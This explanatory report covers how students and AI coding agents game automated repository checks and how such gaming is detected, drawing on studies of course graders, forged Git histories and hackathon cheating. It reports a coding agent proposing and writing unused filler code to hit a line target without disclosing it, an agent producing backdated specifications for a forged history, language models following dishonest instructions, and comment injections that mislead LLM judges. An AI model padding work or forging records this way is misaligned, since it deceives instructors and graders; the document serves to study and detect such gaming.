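# Gaming automated checks of code and repositories: how students and AI agents do it, and what detects it

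## What automated repository checks read, and why it can be faked

An automated repository check is a program that grades, ranks or filters software by inspecting its repository, meaning the project's files and the record of how they changed. Course staff use these checks because they can't read three hundred student projects closely in a week. Hackathon judges use them to rank many entries in an afternoon. People who build AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) use them to score coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop to finish a programming task. A benchmark may need thousands of scores, and the same attempt should get the same score each time.

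The checks mostly compute simple measures. *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (Shakil, Brabrand and Denny, 2027), a study of 260 team repositories from a final-year project course, uses typical definitions. A tool counts the lines of code, excluding blank lines, comments and folders of third-party code. Comment density is the number of comment lines divided by the lines of code. Commit volume is the number of commits, which are saved snapshots of the project, each with an author, dates and a message. Commit frequency is the number of commits divided by the number of days with at least one commit.

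Other checks examine tests, documentation and commit messages. An autograder runs tests on the submitted code and counts the passes. A coverage check measures the share of the code that runs at least once during the tests. A documentation check looks for a README, the file that introduces a project, and for expected sections such as installation instructions. Some checks also read trailers, the labelled lines at the end of a commit message, because they may name the AI tool that wrote the change.

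### Markers and substance

A grader mostly wants to know whether the program works and whether the people named on it did the work. Line counts and comment density answer neither question. They are surface markers: features that a check reads because they usually go with good work. A substance check tests the thing itself, for instance by running the program on inputs its author has never seen, by finding out whether anything uses the code, or by asking the author to explain it. Requirement gaming means meeting the letter of a requirement without its purpose, and surface markers are where it happens most easily. (The border is not always sharp. A passing test comes close to substance if the course wrote the test and kept it hidden. If the student wrote the test, the pass is only a marker.)

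Take an invented course that asks for a program to run a small library: lend a book, take it back, report who has it. The check gives 25 points for each of four things:

- at least 1,000 lines of code
- a comment density of at least 10%
- tests that all pass and cover at least 80% of the lines
- at least 20 commits on at least 10 different days

One submission consists of fifty functions with names like "lend_book" and "find_borrower". Each has three comment lines describing the task in its name and twenty lines of code that move numbers between variables and return nothing. With 150 comment lines to 1,000 lines of code, comment density stays well above 10% even after the test file adds its fifty-odd lines. The test file calls every function once and never checks a result. A test fails only when the code crashes or a comparison is false, so every test passes, and coverage is 100%. Twenty-five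 commits add two functions each, with dates on ten different days. The project scores 100 out of 100, although none of its functions do the tasks they are named after.

Doubling every threshold would not help, because padding is as easy to increase as a threshold. But the project would fail a single functional test that lends a book to someone and then checks whether the program can show who has it.

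Markers can still be informative. *LLM Contribution Summarization in Software Projects* (Ferrão, de Miranda and Soler, 2025) cites a study by Buffardi that found a strong positive correlation between students' contributions to a repository and their teammates' evaluations of them. But once people are rewarded for producing a marker, those who have done the least work have the most reason to fake it, and the correlation that justified the check may no longer hold. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Some courses reward a marker directly. One on AI-assisted development, described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), required applications of at least 100,000 lines.

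A marker can also lose its meaning without any gaming, if it comes to take less effort to produce. In the repositories that Shakil and colleagues measured, the median project grew from 3,400 lines in 2021–2023 to about 10,000 in 2024–2025, and the median number of commits rose from around 100 to around 300. Comment density and the size of individual commits showed no clear trend, so a search for a few giant commits as a sign of AI-written code would have missed this growth. The cause is unknown, because the study did not observe AI use, and staff, assessment criteria and project types changed over the same years. Even so, a threshold that indicated a hard-working team in 2022 indicated an ordinary one in 2025. Shakil and colleagues conclude that code volume and commit counts may no longer reliably reflect effort or learning.

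### Three graders at work

Builders of grading tools know that raw counts are weak, and some have tried to go beyond them. *Improving Grading Outcomes in Software Engineering Projects Through Automated Contributions Summaries* (Presler-Marshall, Heckman and Stolee, 2023) describes one such tool, AutoVCS, built for an introductory Java course at North Carolina State University. Students in the course share a repository in teams of three, and teaching assistants give each student 0, 5 or 10 for their contribution to a weekly lab. Earlier research had found that lines of code were the best available predictor of a team's grade, but still not a good one. Presler-Marshall and colleagues suspected that boilerplate, the routine code that programming tools generate automatically, was part of the problem.

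For each commit, AutoVCS turns the old and new versions of every changed file into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure (its classes, methods and statements) without the spacing. It then finds the edits that turn the old tree into the new one and adds up each student's edits, weighted by type. Re-indenting a thousand lines earns no credit because it doesn't change the tree. AutoVCS also skips four common kinds of boilerplate method. This improves on counting lines, but it still measures how much structure a student added without testing whether that structure does anything, so a Java version of the invented library would get credit for fifty new methods.

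To see whether the summaries helped, Presler-Marshall and colleagues had 13 current or former teaching assistants grade up to 17 lab assignments each, some with summaries and some without. Agreement between graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.286 to 0.609, a large gain but still short of the customary standard of 0.800. In two cases, graders without summaries gave credit to a student who had contributed nothing. Grading got no faster (an average of 6.35 minutes per assignment with summaries and 5.85 without, not a significant difference), but all 13 said they would rather have the summaries. The experiment did not compare the grades with an expert's, so it shows that grading became more consistent but not whether it became more accurate.

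Ferrão and colleagues used language models to read student repositories from a three-week programming sprint at Insper, a college in São Paulo. The sprint ran in both semesters of 2024, with 65 students in total. Its collaboration grade depended partly on a surface marker, a minimum number of commits. The tool starts from Git's "blame" listing, which shows who last changed each line of a file. A smaller model then describes what each file does and what each student added to it, and a larger model writes the report. The tool cost $4 a semester.

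Out of 130 summaries, eight left out some of a student's work and four left out all of it. One credited a student with a feature that somebody else had committed, because a comment in the source code attributed it to that student. Ferrão and colleagues suggest that such "comment injections" could become a category of their own if language models are used more widely to analyze code. An LLM judge, a large language model that grades or ranks code, also reads the comments and is vulnerable to the same trick. Students and instructors also complained that the summaries inflated small jobs, such as editing a README or running a tool that generates starter code. The error counts come from sessions in which students checked the summaries themselves. Students have more reason to report missing work than undeserved credit, so undeserved credit may well be more common than one in 130.

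TRACE, a semi-automated grader by Yu and Zagula (2025), in *TRACE*, casts the widest net. It computes a project score from code complexity, style, duplication, test coverage, documentation, functionality and usability. It computes a contribution score for each student from commits, authorship of the final lines, activity in the issue tracker (the project's list of bugs and tasks) and comments on teammates' code. The default grade is

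Score = 0.6 × project score + 0.4 × contribution score,

and an instructor can change the weights or override the result. Before counting commits, TRACE filters out trivial ones, such as changes to whitespace, minor edits to comments and renamed variables. It also groups commits by time to separate steady work from a last-minute burst, and it flags students who have many commits but few lines to their name.

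The pilot covered 20 students in five teams over eight weeks in spring 2025. TRACE's grades correlated with the instructor's at r = 0.91, grading time fell by 45%, and about 12% of submissions needed manual intervention. The sample is small, and two sets of grades can correlate highly even if one is consistently higher than the other. In the pilot's one case of gaming, a student padded their activity with frequent commits that changed only whitespace or comments. TRACE marked the commits down and flagged the submission, which is encouraging, but the filter was built to catch exactly this kind of padding. Yu and Zagula also report that students liked being able to see the metrics, and suggest that this may have made their participation more consistent. However, students who can see the metrics can also work out what to produce to score well on them.

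### What Git records

All three graders start from the commit history, the sequence of commits that is supposed to show how a project grew, so anything wrong with the history affects their results. Interest in commit histories has grown with AI tools. *Forensics and Feedback at Scale for Digital Assignments* (Iclanzan, 2025), a short conference abstract without results, argues that course staff should use a program to analyse the entire history, because the final submission alone reveals too little about how a student worked. The usefulness of this analysis depends on how far a grader can trust the history, and judging that requires a little knowledge of Git, the version-control system that records the commits.

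A commit in Git points to a snapshot of the project's files. It also holds a message, the names and dates of an author and a committer, and the hash of the commit before it, its parent. A hash is a short fingerprint that Git computes from content, and changing even one character changes the hash. Because each commit's hash covers its parent's hash, it depends on all the history before it. If somebody alters the date on an old commit, that commit's hash changes. Its child then has to point to the new hash, which changes the child's hash, and so on to the end of the chain. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, call this a snowball effect, and note that if a million later commits built on the altered one, new commits would replace them all.

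The hashes expose a rewritten history only to someone who can compare it with a copy of the old chain, or at least its last hash. A grader who sees the repository for the first time can't detect the rewrite from the hashes, because the new chain is as consistent as the original.

Commit dates are even weaker evidence. The author date is when the commit was first made, and the committer date is when it was applied at its current place in the history. In an example in Microsoft's *Git dates*, a developer makes a commit at 19:38:54 and amends it shortly afterwards, which changes the committer date to 19:39:36 but not the author date. Git is designed to work offline, so both dates are recorded on the submitter's machine. According to Git's documentation, the name and email address in a commit come from the user's configuration settings and are stored with a timestamp. The user can also set either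 date by hand, so a commit date is the submitter's claim about when the work happened. It is usually accurate, because most people never change the default.

Microsoft's Azure DevOps, a platform for hosting code, keeps a third date, the push date, which records when a commit first arrived on the server. The push date is not stored in the submitter's local copy. It is an external record, meaning evidence of when and how work was done that the submitter cannot edit. However, it only gives the latest time at which the commit could have been made. A student who worked honestly offline for two weeks and pushed once at the deadline has the same push date as one who made up two weeks of commits that evening.

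An ordinary push adds commits to the server's copy of a repository, while a force push replaces the history stored there with a different one. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, written for people who have published a password by mistake, warns that the replaced commits can remain in other people's copies, in pull requests (proposals to merge a change) that refer to them, and in cached pages that anyone with the old hash can open. An investigator may therefore be able to recover the replaced commits, but needs the old hash or a copy from before the rewrite.

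A rewritten history is weak evidence of forgery, because honest developers rewrite history too. They tidy a branch before merging it or remove a private key, and bots that update dependencies do it routinely. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive copies of 111 million public repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that keeps old histories after owners replace them. They found rewrites in 1.22 million, about 1.1%, though their method misses any commit that a developer replaced before the archive copied it. Of the 8.7 million commits that developers had altered directly, 13.3% had changes only in their metadata, most often the committer date, which changes automatically when a developer amends a commit. Rewriting was also more common in popular projects. About 3.4% of GitHub repositories with 100 to 999 stars (users' bookmarks) had a rewritten history, against 0.3% of those with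 one star or none.

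## A course that required 100,000 lines of code

The course on AI-assisted development required applications of at least 100,000 lines and made students record how they worked, so its gaming cases are unusually well documented. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Gustavo Pinto, Enne Rebeca Silva de Freitas and Danilo Monteiro Ribeiro studied 18 pairs of students in Brazil who had one week to build an application with coding agents. They compared the finished code with the commit histories, the students' conversations with the agents and GitHub's activity log for each repository. From these records, they worked out which pairs had padded their code, how they did it and, in one case, who had suggested it.

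### The assignment

Each pair of students had to write specifications, use coding agents to build an application from them, publish it at a public web address, and expand it to at least 100,000 lines of code. The assignment included the exact command for cloc, a widely used line counter, so students could check their own total. Pinto and colleagues wanted agents to be indispensable, so they set a target far beyond what a pair could type by hand.

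The way of working that the course taught goes by the name of spec-driven development. A person first writes down what a feature should do, what it should leave out and how to tell that it works (the acceptance criteria), and an agent then writes code to match. The course had rules for recording this:

- Each specification has a date in its file name and enters the repository before the code it describes.
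- Each commit ends with two trailers. One names the agent that wrote the change, or gives "none" if a student wrote it by hand. The other names the specification that the change implements.
- The team exports its sessions, meaning its conversations with the agents, and keeps them as part of the project record.

Teams mostly followed the rules that took little effort. Seventeen of the 18 listed a public address, and 269 of the 277 specification files had a date in their names. Teams did worse on rules that needed attention at every step. The median team put both trailers on about 69% of its commits, and three teams put them on none. Three teams recorded no session. One in seven specifications was committed together with the code it was supposed to precede.

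A project called KapiTrace had 17 specifications, all with dates in their names, but 13 contained only a title and the sentence "Details will be added here". The team committed those 13 on the first day and never filled them in. Pinto and colleagues don't count this among their gaming cases, but a check that looked for dated specification files would have given KapiTrace full marks.

Even a complete specification was weak evidence that a student had designed anything. The shortest request for one in the recorded sessions was "you can write the spec". Commits attributed to an agent added 191 of the 277 specifications (69%), commits that students declared as handwritten added three, and commits that didn't declare who wrote them added the other 83. Agents wrote some of those 83 too. The team behind a project called MediaPlay left out the trailers that declare authorship, but its recorded prompts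 show an agent generating all four of its specifications from a one-paragraph description.

As for size, the median project had 11,115 lines, about a ninth of the target. The smallest had 753.

### Three projects that reached the target

Only three projects passed 100,000 lines, and together they made up 69% of all the code in the course. They were also the only projects in which Pinto and colleagues found generated code that the application never uses.

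| Project | Lines counted | Filler | Lines without filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 201,848 | 195,137 | 6,711 |
| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 67,850 | 128,452 |
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 136,991 | 742 |

DeliveryFast is the simplest case. The team's script, "gerador.py" (Portuguese for "generator"), wrote one constant with 24,999 entries and seven files with 3,999 functions each, almost 28,000 functions in all. Each function returns a string of HTML, and the application never calls any of them. One is named "renderModule_cart_400", as if it displayed part of a shopping cart. The filler makes up 99.5% of the project. The team added it in three commits, the second titled "generates volumetric code to reach the cloc target".

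Trim's filler consists of tests, which make up 97% of the project. A script wrote 13 files with 1,000 tests each. None of the files imports any code from the application, so the tests would all still pass if somebody deleted it. They check either properties of a copy of some prepared data or facts that are always true. Test 179 in one series, for example, checks that 179 is no greater than 1,000. The assignment didn't ask for tests, but cloc counts test code like any other code.

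The tests in the invented library project reached full coverage because they called the functions they supposedly tested. Trim's generated tests cover none of the application, so a coverage check would have exposed them. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests fail, would have exposed them too. A count of passing tests would have been misleading, because Trim's script alone produced 13,000 tests, while the other projects had 3,896 between them.

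The case of UmbraTrail, a game, is less clear-cut. A script wrote 920 content files from a few templates, including a series from "ShrineProfilePack1" to "ShrineProfilePack150". No file in the game imports them. They total 57,040 lines, and the generator scripts add another 10,810, partly because they contain source code that also exists elsewhere in the project, which cloc therefore counts twice. Without these files and scripts, the project still has about 128,000 lines, which is above the target.

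The team may have needed the filler only temporarily. The commit that added the content files originally had "~104k loc" (lines of code) in its title. If that was the project's total at the time, the filler took it past 100,000 that day, but the project no longer needed it by the deadline. No other project would have reached the target without filler. Without filler, the course's total output falls by about half, from 781,000 lines to roughly 380,000.

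The other markers in the assignment would not have revealed the padding. Trim had both trailers on every commit, and all 14 of its specifications had dates and acceptance criteria. DeliveryFast had both trailers on 92% of its commits. Nearly all its added lines came from commits that named an existing specification, so its 28,000 unused functions would have counted as properly specified work by that measure.

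### Specifications from before the project began

The UmbraTrail team also forged its commit history. On 6 October a student asked the agent for specifications that would appear to date from the first day of commits, adding that "it cannot be from today". That afternoon, GitHub's activity log recorded a new backup branch (a separate line of commits) whose name means "main before specs", then two force pushes and the deletion of the backup branch.

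The original history had 39 commits and no specifications. The history the team submitted had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Three of those 22 were dated before the repository existed.

The forged specifications look good on the study's measures. Of UmbraTrail's 23 specification files, 22 have a date in their names, 96% have acceptance criteria, and none was committed together with code. In KapiTrace, 76% were committed with code, and in another project, CourtAuctions, all of them were. A grader who checked only whether the specifications came first would have ranked UmbraTrail above both. The team neglected only one marker, the trailers, which appear on 5% of its commits. As a result, the study attributes only 4% of UmbraTrail's specifications to an agent, although a student had asked an agent for them.

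### What the audit checked

Pinto and colleagues used automatic checks to search all 18 repositories, then inspected the results by hand. The checks produced a great many false alarms.

One check looked for unreachable code files, which nothing else in the project uses, and found candidates in 17 of the 18 projects. Only three projects contained filler, so the check raised false alarms in at least 14 of the other 15. Some of the files it flagged were framework entry points, which a web framework often finds by name or location and runs itself, so no other file has to import them. Others were database migrations, small scripts that change a database's structure and that a separate tool runs in order.

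A check for tests that import no application code flagged 11 projects. It fits Trim's case exactly, but in other projects it flagged tests that send requests to the running application, as a browser would. These tests need no imports, and they can be more demanding than tests that call one function at a time because they pass only if the whole application works. Automatically deducting marks for tests without imports would have penalised good practice.

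Searching for generator scripts worked better. All three padded projects had one, and the check produced false alarms in at most six projects. But developers have many ordinary reasons to write a script that produces files, so a script alone is not evidence of padding. A reviewer also needs to know what it writes and whether the application uses it.

The audit also looked for duplicated code, meaning functions or files that seem to come from one template. This check works well for DeliveryFast's functions and UmbraTrail's content files. It would miss filler made of verbose but distinct functions, as Pinto and colleagues point out, so their three cases are a lower bound. Two other teams came close to that kind of padding. The students behind Booklt asked their agent to write code "in more lines", and those behind HealthOS asked for "rich business methods" to help reach the target. The audit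 found no templated or unused code in either project, but none of these checks would detect an agent writing forty lines where ten would do if the application runs all forty.

Manual inspection ruled out every candidate outside the three padded projects. Staff can feasibly inspect 18 repositories by hand, but in a course with 300 projects, a check that flags 17 out of 18 would flag about 283, and staff would have to read nearly everything again. It would probably help to measure what share of a project's lines is unused, instead of checking whether it has any unused files. Filler made up 99.5% of DeliveryFast, 97% of Trim and about a third of UmbraTrail, and entry points and migrations would rarely make up such a large share of a project.

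Reading the commit messages would have been quicker still. DeliveryFast's mentioned the cloc target, and the message for the single commit that added Trim's tests begins "absurd increase in the metrics". These students made little effort to hide what they did. Pinto and colleagues observe that every case was visible in the record, and they credit the record-keeping rules for this. That's fair, but an audit can only find cases that leave traces, and a team that padded its code and wrote ordinary commit messages would have been harder to catch.

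GitHub's activity log was the decisive source on the rewritten history. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains that the log lists pushes, merges, force pushes, and branch creations and deletions, and shows which account was responsible for each. A reader can filter the list for force pushes and compare the repository before and after each one. Until May 2023, anyone who wanted to see the pushes had to contact GitHub's support team, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023), but now anyone with read access to a repository can open the log.

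A force push alone would have been weak evidence, but GitHub was still serving the commits it had replaced. Pinto and colleagues could therefore compare the two histories and see that the first had no specifications. They also had the student's request to the agent.

### Thirteen commits on the full minute

The timestamps in the forged history are suspicious too. Git records the time of a commit to the second. If people commit whenever they finish a piece of work, the seconds are close to random, and about one commit in 60 falls exactly on the minute. Someone who makes up a time is more likely to write 14:30:00 than 14:30:37.

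Of UmbraTrail's 22 specification commits, 13 had seconds equal to zero. By chance, one would expect 22/60, or about 0.37. The probability of exactly 13 is

C(22, 13) × (1/60)¹³ × (59/60)⁹ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The first factor, C(22, 13) = 497,420, is the number of ways to choose which 13 of the 22 commits fall on the minute. The second is the probability that all 13 of those do, and the third is the probability that the other nine don't. Adding the probabilities of 14 through 22 such commits raises the total by only about 1%. Pinto and colleagues report the result as p < 10⁻¹⁷.

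A grader could use the same formula to set a threshold. An honest project with 22 specification commits has a 31% chance of at least one on the full minute, so a single one is no reason for suspicion. Four projects in the course had at least one, but only UmbraTrail had a number that was unlikely to occur by chance. The chance of two or more is about 5%, and of three or more about 0.6%. In a class of 18 honest teams with 22 specification commits each, flagging every team with two or more would falsely accuse about one team each time the course ran, while a threshold of three would falsely accuse one team in about ten runs.

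A pattern too improbable to be a coincidence can still have an honest cause, such as a tool that rounds times to the minute. *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) reports that among about 54 million commits in public repositories, almost 50,000 had dates before November 1990, when the first version of CVS, a version-control system much older than Git, came out. It also reports more than 80,000 commits, from over 57,000 projects, dated earlier than a parent commit, which shouldn't happen if the dates are correct. Many of these errors came from automated tools, such as git-svn, which connects Git to an older version-control system. Wrongly set computer clocks are another possible cause.

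Some false commit dates are jokes. The history of the programming language Go begins with a commit dated 1972 under Brian Kernighan's name, which *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) interprets as a tribute to his "hello world" example.

The three UmbraTrail commits dated before the repository existed also need careful interpretation. Students may start a project on their own computer and create the GitHub repository a few days later, so the first commits can be older than the repository. If three early dates were the only evidence in a different project, they would justify only a question to the team. Timestamps alone would catch only a forger who was careless about the seconds. They are stronger evidence here because they agree with the activity log and the recovered history.

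### What the agents did

In DeliveryFast, the agent proposed the filler. A student asked, "I need 100k lines of code. What do I have to do?" The agent replied that writing that much by hand would be infeasible and that generating the code automatically was one possibility, then wrote a script to do it. When the student asked again, the agent raised the number of functions per file from 1,500 to 4,000. It never mentioned that the application would not use these functions.

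UmbraTrail's agent instead warned a student that numbered files created only to reach the target would be "artificial inflation to deceive the academic metric". The team committed its content files a day later. The Trim team recorded no session, so the only trace of an agent is a trailer naming Antigravity, Google's coding tool, on the commit that added the tests. It is unknown whether a student or the agent thought of the tests.

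The three teams used different tools. DeliveryFast's team named ChatGPT and Gemini, and UmbraTrail's named Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But one case each is too little evidence to conclude that some tools are more honest than others. How students word the request may matter as much. The ElectionOps team told its agent that the line count "must be a consequence of the functional growth of the platform". Its project reached 79,741 lines, the most of any team that missed the target, and the audit found no filler in it.

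Pinto and colleagues conclude that agents did not create the incentive to game the target but "lowered its cost to a prompt". Agents may have saved little effort on the padding, since students on such a course could have written a short loop to generate thousands of numbered functions without any AI. The forged specifications are a better example. A person would need many hours to make up twenty-two documents with plausible features and acceptance criteria, and the UmbraTrail team replaced its history on the same day the student asked for them.

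Using an agent can also make cheating feel less wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a simple program report for them. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75% chose honest reports. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal lets people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. DeliveryFast's student likewise gave the agent a number and left the method to it.

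In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. People followed only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models followed about 60% to 95%. These models ranged from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were old by 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the tools the students used. UmbraTrail's agent, for example, did object. However, *CheatBench* (2026) found that telling recent agents not to cheat on a task reduces cheating but does not eliminate it.

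### A target that almost nobody could reach

The students who answered the study's survey spent a median of eight hours on the assignment. At that rate, a pair would have had to add more than 6,000 lines an hour to reach the target, far more than anyone can read. One student said they reviewed little of the agent's code because of the stress of the 100,000 lines and a lack of time. Others complained about the agents' subscription costs and usage limits.

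So the fact that all three teams above the target had padded their code is largely explained by how high the target was. Twelve of the 18 projects, including Trim's, would have met a target of 5,000 lines without any filler. It is impossible to tell from this course whether any of the other six teams would then have padded their code.

The rate of three teams in 18 (17%) is a poor estimate of how common such gaming is. Even for a random sample of 18 student teams, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 41%. These pairs were not a random sample, since they had chosen an elective course at one university, and they may have been keener on AI than their peers. They also knew that the record counted towards their grade, which may have made some of them more careful about what they declared. The study had no comparison group, such as a class with the same target and no agents, so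 it can't show how much of the gaming was due to the agents. There is even less evidence on who proposed the filler, because only the DeliveryFast team recorded the session that produced it.

For future courses, Pinto and colleagues suggest short oral checks (58% of the surveyed students could not explain any part of their code to a colleague) and a target based on scope, such as the number of features that demonstrably meet their acceptance criteria. A scope target would have excluded all the filler in these three projects. But if teams write the criteria themselves, an agent can produce trivial features with trivial criteria as easily as it can produce lines of code, so staff would have to set the criteria or at least approve them.

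They also want software to enforce the process rules. A continuous integration service, which runs checks whenever new code reaches the server, could reject commits that have no specification, or that add a specification and its code together. This would have stopped UmbraTrail's first commits on the day the team made them, when the students could still have written real specifications. But it would have accepted KapiTrace's placeholders, as long as the team committed them before the code.

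## Commit histories rewritten to look like steady work

At a hackathon, teams compete for prizes by building software in a short time, often a weekend. Judges see little of the work being done, so many read the commit history to decide whether a team built its project during the event. A dishonest team tries to make old work look new, the reverse of what UmbraTrail's team did when it backdated its specifications.

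### What judges look for

Major League Hacking (MLH), an organisation that supports student hackathons, advises organisers to check every winning project for cheating. MLH's *Cheating Check* includes questions about the repository. Did the team start before the event? Is there one big commit at the beginning? Does the README mention a different hackathon? Is every team member contributing? Other questions concern evidence outside the repository, such as whether a team member has already submitted the project elsewhere.

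According to MLH, these signs are a reason to talk to the team, ask who worked on what and have somebody explain a randomly chosen part, but they should not lead to immediate disqualification. A single commit at the end of the event doesn't justify disqualification, because some participants are beginners who don't know how to use Git.

Devfolio, a platform that hosts hackathons, is stricter. Teams must start their projects when the event begins unless the organisers decide otherwise, though they may use open-source libraries and starter kits. Devfolio's *Judging* requires version control throughout and warns that submissions with a single commit or "suspicious repo activity" may be disqualified "unless verified". It doesn't define either phrase. The single-commit rule is hardest on honest beginners who commit only once, because a team that knows the rule can easily submit an old project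 with more than one commit.

Some programs automate these checks. Uppala's *S.A.L.T. (Same As Last Time)* compares commit dates with the event dates and searches for the team's earlier submissions. Another service, HackVerify, tells organisers in *Automated Hackathon Cheat Checking* to expect false positives and false negatives, and to treat a report as the start of their own investigation.

Vignesh Durai trusts commit histories more in *The Git Log Never Lies* (2026). Durai, who manages software engineers, judged ten projects that teams had built in 72 hours, and read each commit log before any code. He preferred logs that showed the work in a dozen or so steps, such as setting up the project, adding a login and fixing a bug, to a log where all 6,000 lines appeared in one commit. He called the correlation between step-by-step histories and good code in this batch "nearly perfect".

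Ten projects and one judge are little evidence, and a judge who reads the log first may rate the code more generously. Durai mainly argues that logs and similar traces can't mislead because they "weren't written to impress a judge", but this is true only as long as participants don't know that judges read them.

Durai's other checks are harder to game because they compare a project's claims with its code. One team advertised AI analysis in its README, but the code contained only fixed text patterns. Another project had a button labelled "Execute Fix" that played a three-second animation and fixed nothing. A test file imported a module that didn't exist, so its tests could never have run. Rewriting the commit history would not have hidden any of these problems.

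### A stolen project with a convincing history

*Cheatathon*, a demonstration project published on the hackathon site Devpost, copies somebody else's public repository, puts the user's name on every commit and changes the dates to fall within the hackathon. It spaces the commits at random intervals to imitate a team working through the night.

The rewritten history would pass most of the checks above. The project appears to start after the opening ceremony, and it has more than one commit if the original did. It shows real step-by-step development because somebody did build it that way, but earlier and under another name. The test for commits on the full minute, which gave strong evidence against UmbraTrail, would probably find nothing, since random intervals don't make round times more likely.

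The second half of *Cheatathon* is a detector that doesn't check the commit history. A language model from the Llama family generates search terms from the suspect code. The program uses them to search GitHub, selects the 20 most similar repositories and looks for lines they share with the submission. *Cheatathon*'s description calls the detector "working" but doesn't give how many copies it caught or how many honest projects it flagged.

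The approach can only find an original if it is public and the search turns it up. Two honest projects can share many lines if both began with the same starter kit. Comparing lines also works less well once somebody has reworded the code, and *Cheatathon* lists "Using AI to rewrite the codebase" as its own next step.

### Why honest developers rewrite history

Even if a judge can prove that a team rewrote its history, the team may have had a harmless reason. The best evidence comes from the study by Rapaport and colleagues, who found rewritten histories in 1.22 million public repositories and examined where the rewrites happened and what changed.

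Software Heritage's crawlers visit public repositories from time to time and store a complete copy at each visit. The archive's August 2024 dataset covered more than 310 million repositories and software packages. Rapaport and colleagues dropped 199 million of them because the crawlers had visited them fewer than two times, leaving no copies to compare. In the remaining 111 million Git repositories, they looked for commits that were in one copy of a branch and missing from the next.

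Changing an old commit replaces every commit after it, so a simple count of alterations across all branches reaches 12.5 billion. Rapaport and colleagues traced these alterations back to the oldest commits affected, which somebody had changed directly. These are the 8.7 million "rewritten histories" in the study's abstract.

Pull request branches, where developers often tidy their commits before merging, accounted for 37.6% of the alterations. Another 9.6% came from the branches of Renovate, a bot that updates a project's dependencies and rewrites its own proposals when they go out of date. Main branches, which other people expect to stay stable, accounted for 11.4%.

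About 77% of the directly altered commits had changes to files, and about 10% had only moved to another branch. The rest, in which only the metadata changed, resemble the output of *Cheatathon*, which changes names and dates but not files. They include about 667,000 commits with a new author and 769,000 with a new author date. A developer who corrected a wrongly configured email address would leave the same kind of change, so a new name on an old commit does not prove theft.

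The first of two case studies on motives concerns secrets such as passwords and private keys. Rapaport and colleagues found 13 million alterations, in about 75,000 repositories, that removed files with names typical of secrets. They checked a random sample by hand and confirmed that the files contained sensitive information. The motive is innocent, but rewriting the history is a poor remedy because the archive still has the old copy and the owner has to replace the key anyway.

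The other case study is about software licences. In 32,169 repositories, somebody had altered, moved or deleted licence files in the history of the main branch. Where a licence detector could identify the text before and after, 79% of the changes were small, such as a new version of the same licence, and 14% replaced the licence completely. A complete replacement can harm users, who may no longer be able to find the version they had the right to use, but it is unrelated to faking work.

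Rapaport and colleagues built GitHistorian to make such changes visible. A developer loads a database of known alterations and gives the tool a repository's address, and the tool lists the altered commits with the branch and the kind of change. It can also run automatically whenever the developer downloads updates. This is a useful warning for a company that depends on an open-source library. It would rarely help a hackathon judge, because a repository only gets into the database if the archive copied it both before and after the rewrite, and the archive may never copy a weekend project.

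GitHistorian would not detect *Cheatathon*'s rewrites either, because *Cheatathon* rewrites the history before publishing it at a new address, where no earlier copy exists. GitHistorian also can't yet separate malicious rewrites from legitimate ones, a problem Rapaport and colleagues leave to future work.

Judges who treat every rewritten history as an offence risk accusing innocent teams. In a hypothetical hackathon with 200 teams, suppose four submit old projects with forged histories, and another 20 force-push to remove a password or tidy their commits. Even if all four forgers also force-pushed, a check for force pushes would flag 24 teams, 20 of them innocent.

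Some developers objected for a similar reason when GitHub made its activity log public. DevClass, a news site for programmers, quoted one who called it dangerous to let strangers see the contents of force pushes, because people use them to delete keys they have published by mistake. A thief could find those keys through the same log that a judge uses to recover a replaced history.

### Orderly commits made after the work

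*Cheatathon* needs an existing history to copy. A team with finished code and no history could instead ask a coding agent to divide the code into a plausible series of commits. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a closely related skill for an honest purpose. Agents often deliver an hour's work as one large change, and a reviewer can understand it more easily as separate commits, each with one purpose.

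Lin and colleagues took 800 real episodes from ten well-known Python projects, each a run of two to eight consecutive commits by one developer with at most 48 hours between one commit and the next. They merged each episode's commits into one large change and gave it to an agent together with the code as it stood before. Without seeing the commit messages or history, the agent had to sort the hunks (unbroken blocks of added or deleted lines) into commits and put the commits in order. The median episode had 12 hunks in six files.

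They scored the results in three ways:

- **Replay.** A program applies the agent's commits one after another and measures how often this works without a conflict.
- **Agreement with the developer.** The adjusted Rand index considers every pair of hunks (66 pairs for 12 hunks) and checks whether the agent and the developer agree on keeping the two together or apart. It then corrects for chance, so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than random.
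- **Containment.** A program undoes one commit at a time and runs the tests again. If each commit has one purpose, a given test should fail for only one of them. The score is the share of test failures for which this holds.

Replay turned out to be easy. Every method except random grouping scored at least 0.988, including the trivial one of putting everything in a single commit. Agreement was much lower:

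| Method | Agreement with the developer | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.459 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 | 0.871 |
| One commit per file | 0.340 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 | 0.827 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 | 0.780 |
| The developers' own commits | 1 | 0.922 |

Two of the four agents did worse than the simple rule of making one commit per changed file. Typical mistakes were grouping unrelated changes in the same file and putting a test with the nearest change instead of the one it belonged to.

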